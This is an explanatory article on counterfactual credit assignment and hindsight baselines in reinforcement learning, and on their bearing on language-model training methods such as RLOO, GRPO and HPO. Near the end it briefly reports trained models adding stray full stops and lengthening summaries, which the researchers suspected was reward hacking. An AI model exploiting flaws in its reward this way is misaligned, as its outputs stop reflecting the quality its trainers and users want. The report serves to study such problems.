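CCA solved all the problems in under 500 million steps. Actor-critic learned the easy ones but still could not reliably solve the hard ones after 2 billion. Both versions of HCA learned almost nothing on the hard problems, so the paper leaves out their curves.

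Mesnard and colleagues also varied how much of the future the hindsight network received. The less it received, the worse CCA did on the hard problems, because it missed more of the rewards it needed to account for. In a separate test, the network received the whole episode, but training passed errors back through only a limited number of steps. This had little effect on the hard problems, so CCA can use information from far in the future without passing errors back through a long sequence.

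A task in the QCA paper also used pairs of rooms, but with a different kind of noise. The agent chose between two coloured squares and immediately received 1 for the good one or 0 for the bad one, plus a random amount between 0 and 5. The next room contained a square whose colour revealed the random amount. CCA and hindsight QCA, the two methods that used this information, came close to the maximum of nine correct choices per episode. The plain policy gradient stayed at 4.5, the score for guessing, and ordinary QCA did only slightly better.

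### Scale and reception

The original tests were all bandits or small grid worlds, and Mesnard and colleagues left more complex environments to future work. The QCA experiments used similar small worlds. Kim and colleagues tested CCA only on bandits. They share no authors with the CCA paper and have published their code. None of these experiments shows whether the hindsight network and the classifier would stay in balance in a much larger problem.

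In a survey, Pignatelli, Mesnard and colleagues sort credit assignment methods by the difficulties each addresses. Depth is the delay between an action and its outcome, density is how often actions influence outcomes, and breadth is the number of paths to the same outcome. They list CCA as addressing density and breadth but not depth, yet they praise its results on tasks with delayed effects.

In the key-and-door tasks, CCA had an advantage only when the value of the apples varied, although the delay was the same in both versions. These results suggest that the advantage came from handling variation in unrelated rewards rather than from handling the delay itself.

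The survey also notes that CCA's measure of credit does not support bootstrapping, the common practice of updating a forecast from a later forecast instead of waiting for the final return. An agent using CCA must therefore finish an episode before it can get an unbiased estimate of how good its actions were, which is a drawback when episodes are very long.

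## What the idea means for training language models from feedback

After CCA, Mesnard co-wrote three papers on training language models from feedback. In this kind of training, people or another AI model judge a language model's responses, and their judgments serve as rewards. Usually, a rater first picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any single response. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score.

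### Mesnard's papers on feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared feedback from human raters with feedback from an AI rater. They used REINFORCE with an ordinary learned baseline, V(X_t). The reward model scores only complete responses, and the discount factor is 1, so the return is the same at every step. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time after training on AI feedback and 73% after training on human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant.

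*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. The language model is trained against a rival policy, such as a mixture of its current and starting versions, and its reward is the probability that its response is preferred to the rival's. The baseline is the constant 1/2, the score of any response against itself, so the method needs no value network.

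CCA suggests using the rival's response in the baseline for this game. That response would qualify as a hindsight feature because the two policies write their responses separately. Suppose the rival writes a poor response, which the language model's responses would beat with probability 0.8 on average. A response that wins with probability 0.7 is then worse than usual, but the constant baseline of 0.5 gives it an advantage of 0.2. A baseline that uses the rival's response gives it an advantage of −0.1.

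The third paper, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has no separate baseline. The language model writes two responses at each training step, and an AI rater picks one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss in the form used by direct preference optimization (DPO). Training with this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both probabilities measured against a reference model's.

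None of the three methods uses a hindsight baseline, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Munos and colleagues cite CCA. Munos also co-wrote the CCA paper, but that is not evidence that it influenced his work with these colleagues. Lee and colleagues leave to future work the related question of how AI feedback could help with "granular credit assignment".

### RLOO and GRPO

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes text generation in terms of states and actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. The only reward comes after the last token.

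Many current methods compare several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value network. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), on which Kim and colleagues built their counterfactual method, samples m responses and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the other m − 1. This mean is an action-independent baseline because the model samples the responses independently.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The effect of including the response's own reward follows from a line of algebra:

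r_j − (mean of all m rewards) = ((m − 1)/m) × (r_j − mean of the other m − 1 rewards)

This mild form of leakage shrinks every update by the same factor but does not change the average direction, so a higher learning rate makes up the difference. If two of four responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, RLOO gives each correct response an advantage of 2/3, while GRPO's subtraction gives 1/2, three-quarters as much.

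Dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages more for some prompts than for others. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the advantages. If nine in ten are correct, it is 0.3 and the advantages more than triple. Training therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that this biases the objective without improving results.

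Their own method is meant for small groups of responses, whose mean reward is a noisy estimate of the expected reward. It mixes the mean reward of the other responses to a prompt with the mean for other prompts in the batch. This gives a better estimate of the ordinary baseline, and the method outperformed RLOO on maths problems with four responses per prompt. Like RLOO and GRPO, it uses no information about chance events that affected only one response.

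RLOO and GRPO also give every token in a response the same advantage, so the opening pleasantries get as much credit as the decisive step. A learned baseline such as Lee and colleagues' V(X_t) can give tokens different advantages without using hindsight. If the final reward is 1, a token written when the expected reward was 0.5 has an advantage of 0.5, and one written after the expected reward had risen to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1.

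### How much luck there is to remove

If the whole response counts as a single action, a hindsight baseline may have nothing to add. Suppose the reward model always gives the same score to the same response. The reward r is then a function of the prompt x and the response alone, so a feature Φ that is independent of the response carries no information about the reward either:

E[r | x, Φ] = E[r | x] = V(x)

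The method could help a little more when applied to individual tokens, because the model chooses the later tokens partly at random. But those tokens also depend on the earlier ones. If a model opens a proof by saying it will use induction, almost any summary of what follows will reveal that choice. The random numbers used to pick the later tokens are independent of the opening, but the same numbers would produce different text after a different opening, so they are unlikely to help much in predicting the reward.

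Agents that use tools or deal with people are more exposed to luck from their environment. A search engine may be down, or a customer may have a fixed budget that the agent cannot see. A hindsight baseline could include both facts if the agent's actions do not affect them. It could not include the search results, which depend on the agent's query, or the customer's latest offer, which is a reply to the agent's own.

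Researchers were already choosing such information by hand before CCA. Mesnard and colleagues cite a StarCraft II agent whose baseline used the opponent's private observations during training, and agents that learned control from images while their baselines used the simulator's full state. In each case, the designers needed privileged information and had to know that it was independent of the action.

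A critic, or value network, for a language model could use the reference answer in the same way. The answer satisfies action-independence if it was fixed before the model began to write, but a grader's comments on the finished response would not, because they depend on what the model wrote.

An ideal forecaster could work out the reference answer to a maths problem from the problem alone. A real value network would still benefit from being given the answer, because it could then judge a half-finished solution without solving the problem itself. For a question about a future election, the prompt does not determine the answer, so the result is luck in CCA's sense. But every response to the question is scored against the same result, so RLOO's baseline already accounts for it.

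### Generous and harsh raters

Luck can also affect the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two responses, with true qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. The response is scored by one of two raters, assigned at random. The generous rater adds 0.4 to its true quality, and the harsh one subtracts 0.4.

| Response quality | Rater | Reward | Advantage, baseline of 0.55 | Advantage, baseline using the rater |
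|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Generous | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | Harsh | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Generous | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | Harsh | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

The ordinary baseline is the overall average, 0.55. A baseline that depends on the rater is 0.95 for the generous one and 0.15 for the harsh one. If a single parameter controls the choice through a logistic curve, the average update is 0.025 with either baseline. With the ordinary baseline, individual updates have a standard deviation of 0.2, so it takes 64 responses for the standard error of their average to fall to 0.025. With the rater-dependent baseline, every update is exactly 0.025.

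This works only because raters are assigned at random. Suppose instead that someone reads the responses first and always sends the better one to the harsh rater. The better response then earns 0.2 and the weaker one 0.9. Because the rater's identity now reveals which response the model wrote, the baseline that uses it equals the reward. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing.

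The ordinary baseline gives advantages of −0.35 and 0.35, so training makes the model more likely to write the weaker response. The gradient is correct for the rewards the model receives, but those rewards no longer reflect quality.

Another, simpler remedy with random assignment is to have the same rater score both responses. The difference is 0.1 whichever rater it is, so nobody needs to know how generous that rater tends to be. Mesnard's three feedback papers all use comparisons between responses, which cancel any constant offset of this kind but not a taste that favours one of the two responses, such as a preference for short answers.

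AI raters also have their own bias, because the order of the two responses can sway them. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. When they swapped the order, the smallest model chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. They therefore asked the AI rater about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. When a second judgment is this easy to get, averaging out the effect of order is easier than building a baseline that accounts for it.

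### Hindsight in language-agent training

*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applies hindsight to agents that take many turns. GRPO's baseline estimates the agent's chance of success at the start of the episode. After a successful search, that chance may be much higher, but the baseline stays the same. In a search experiment, this mismatch could worsen as Jiang and colleagues allowed the agent more turns.

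Mishra and colleagues describe a similar mismatch, in tasks with a reward at each step, as a bias that grows with every turn. The mismatch biases the advantage estimate, but it adds nothing to the policy gradient on average because it depends only on the state the agent has reached. An ordinary baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged for the same reason. The mismatch does add variance, which Jiang and colleagues show is proportional to the square of the gap between the baseline and the best possible one.

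Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), gives each step its own score:

1. The agent plays a group of episodes, each of which succeeds or fails.
2. An encoder turns each pair of state and action into a point in space, placing pairs with similar meanings close together. Two wordings of the same search query therefore count as nearly the same action.
3. The algorithm compares the points from all episodes with those from successful ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The calculation also gives each point a score, which tends to be higher where successes are more concentrated.
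4. The algorithm rescales these scores and averages them with GRPO's usual advantages, which get twice the weight.

The online version takes its successful episodes from the current batch. The offline version uses eight successful episodes per question, collected in advance with the initial model.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. SearchQA combines seven question-answering benchmarks and allows up to four turns with a search engine. TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft, allows up to 30 turns. The comparison includes PPO, a common method that learns a value network. All scores are percentages.

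| Method | SearchQA, 3B | SearchQA, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| HPO, online | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| HPO, offline | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

The online version gives the fairer comparison because the offline one has extra successful episodes to learn from. It beats the better of the two older methods by 2.8 to 4 points. Jiang and colleagues saved each model every 50 training steps and reported the best result on the test data, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat too high. Computing the step scores added about 0.8% to the training time.

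In another test, they trained the 3B model on the step scores alone, and it did only slightly worse. The method still needs outcomes to select the successful episodes.

HPO is mathematically closer to HCA than to CCA. It starts from the probability of an action given the return, which is also the central quantity in return-based HCA. HPO uses the outcome as evidence about which actions were good, whereas CCA removes any information about the action from its hindsight feature. The HPO paper cites neither HCA nor CCA, so there is no documented influence from either method.

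HPO also does not control for luck. It counts an episode that succeeded because the search engine happened to return the right page as a success like any other, and luck averages out only over many episodes. Jiang and colleagues treat similar actions alike, accepting some bias to reduce variance.

### Better credit and better rewards

CCA and HPO both take the reward as given. CCA's baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing what the model is learning to maximise. If a reward model favours long answers, better credit assignment will help the language model learn more quickly to write long answers.

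Lee and colleagues ran into problems of this sort. Their trained models often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of summaries, which they suspected was reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward. The summaries also grew from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI feedback, and adjusting for length lowered the 71% win rate to 59%. If the reward model gave higher scores for the extra full stops, more accurate credit for each token would not have taught the model to stop adding them.

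The same paper reports gains from changing the reward while keeping the learning algorithm the same. In one version, the reward came from a model trained on a small AI rater's comparisons. In another, the same rater scored each response directly from 1 to 10. Evaluators preferred the summaries to those of the starting model 68% of the time in the first version and 74% in the second. Jiang and colleagues instead kept the task's reward and changed how the algorithm divided the credit.

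An AI rater stands in for human judgment. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), two central questions are how closely the rater matches that judgment and how its biases affect later learning. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tries to improve the rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, and another copy of the model scores them. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert and gives the scoring model written feedback. The aim is to nearly match the results of training on the expert's own scores while using fewer of its judgments.

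Even accurate ratings don't settle what the model should maximise. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first type is slightly less common than the others, a standard reward model scores response 1 slightly higher than the other responses, and a language model that maximises this score will always choose it. The game-based method instead chooses each response about a third of the time. A baseline that used each rater's type could help the score-maximising model learn from fewer ratings, but that model would still learn to choose response 1 every time.
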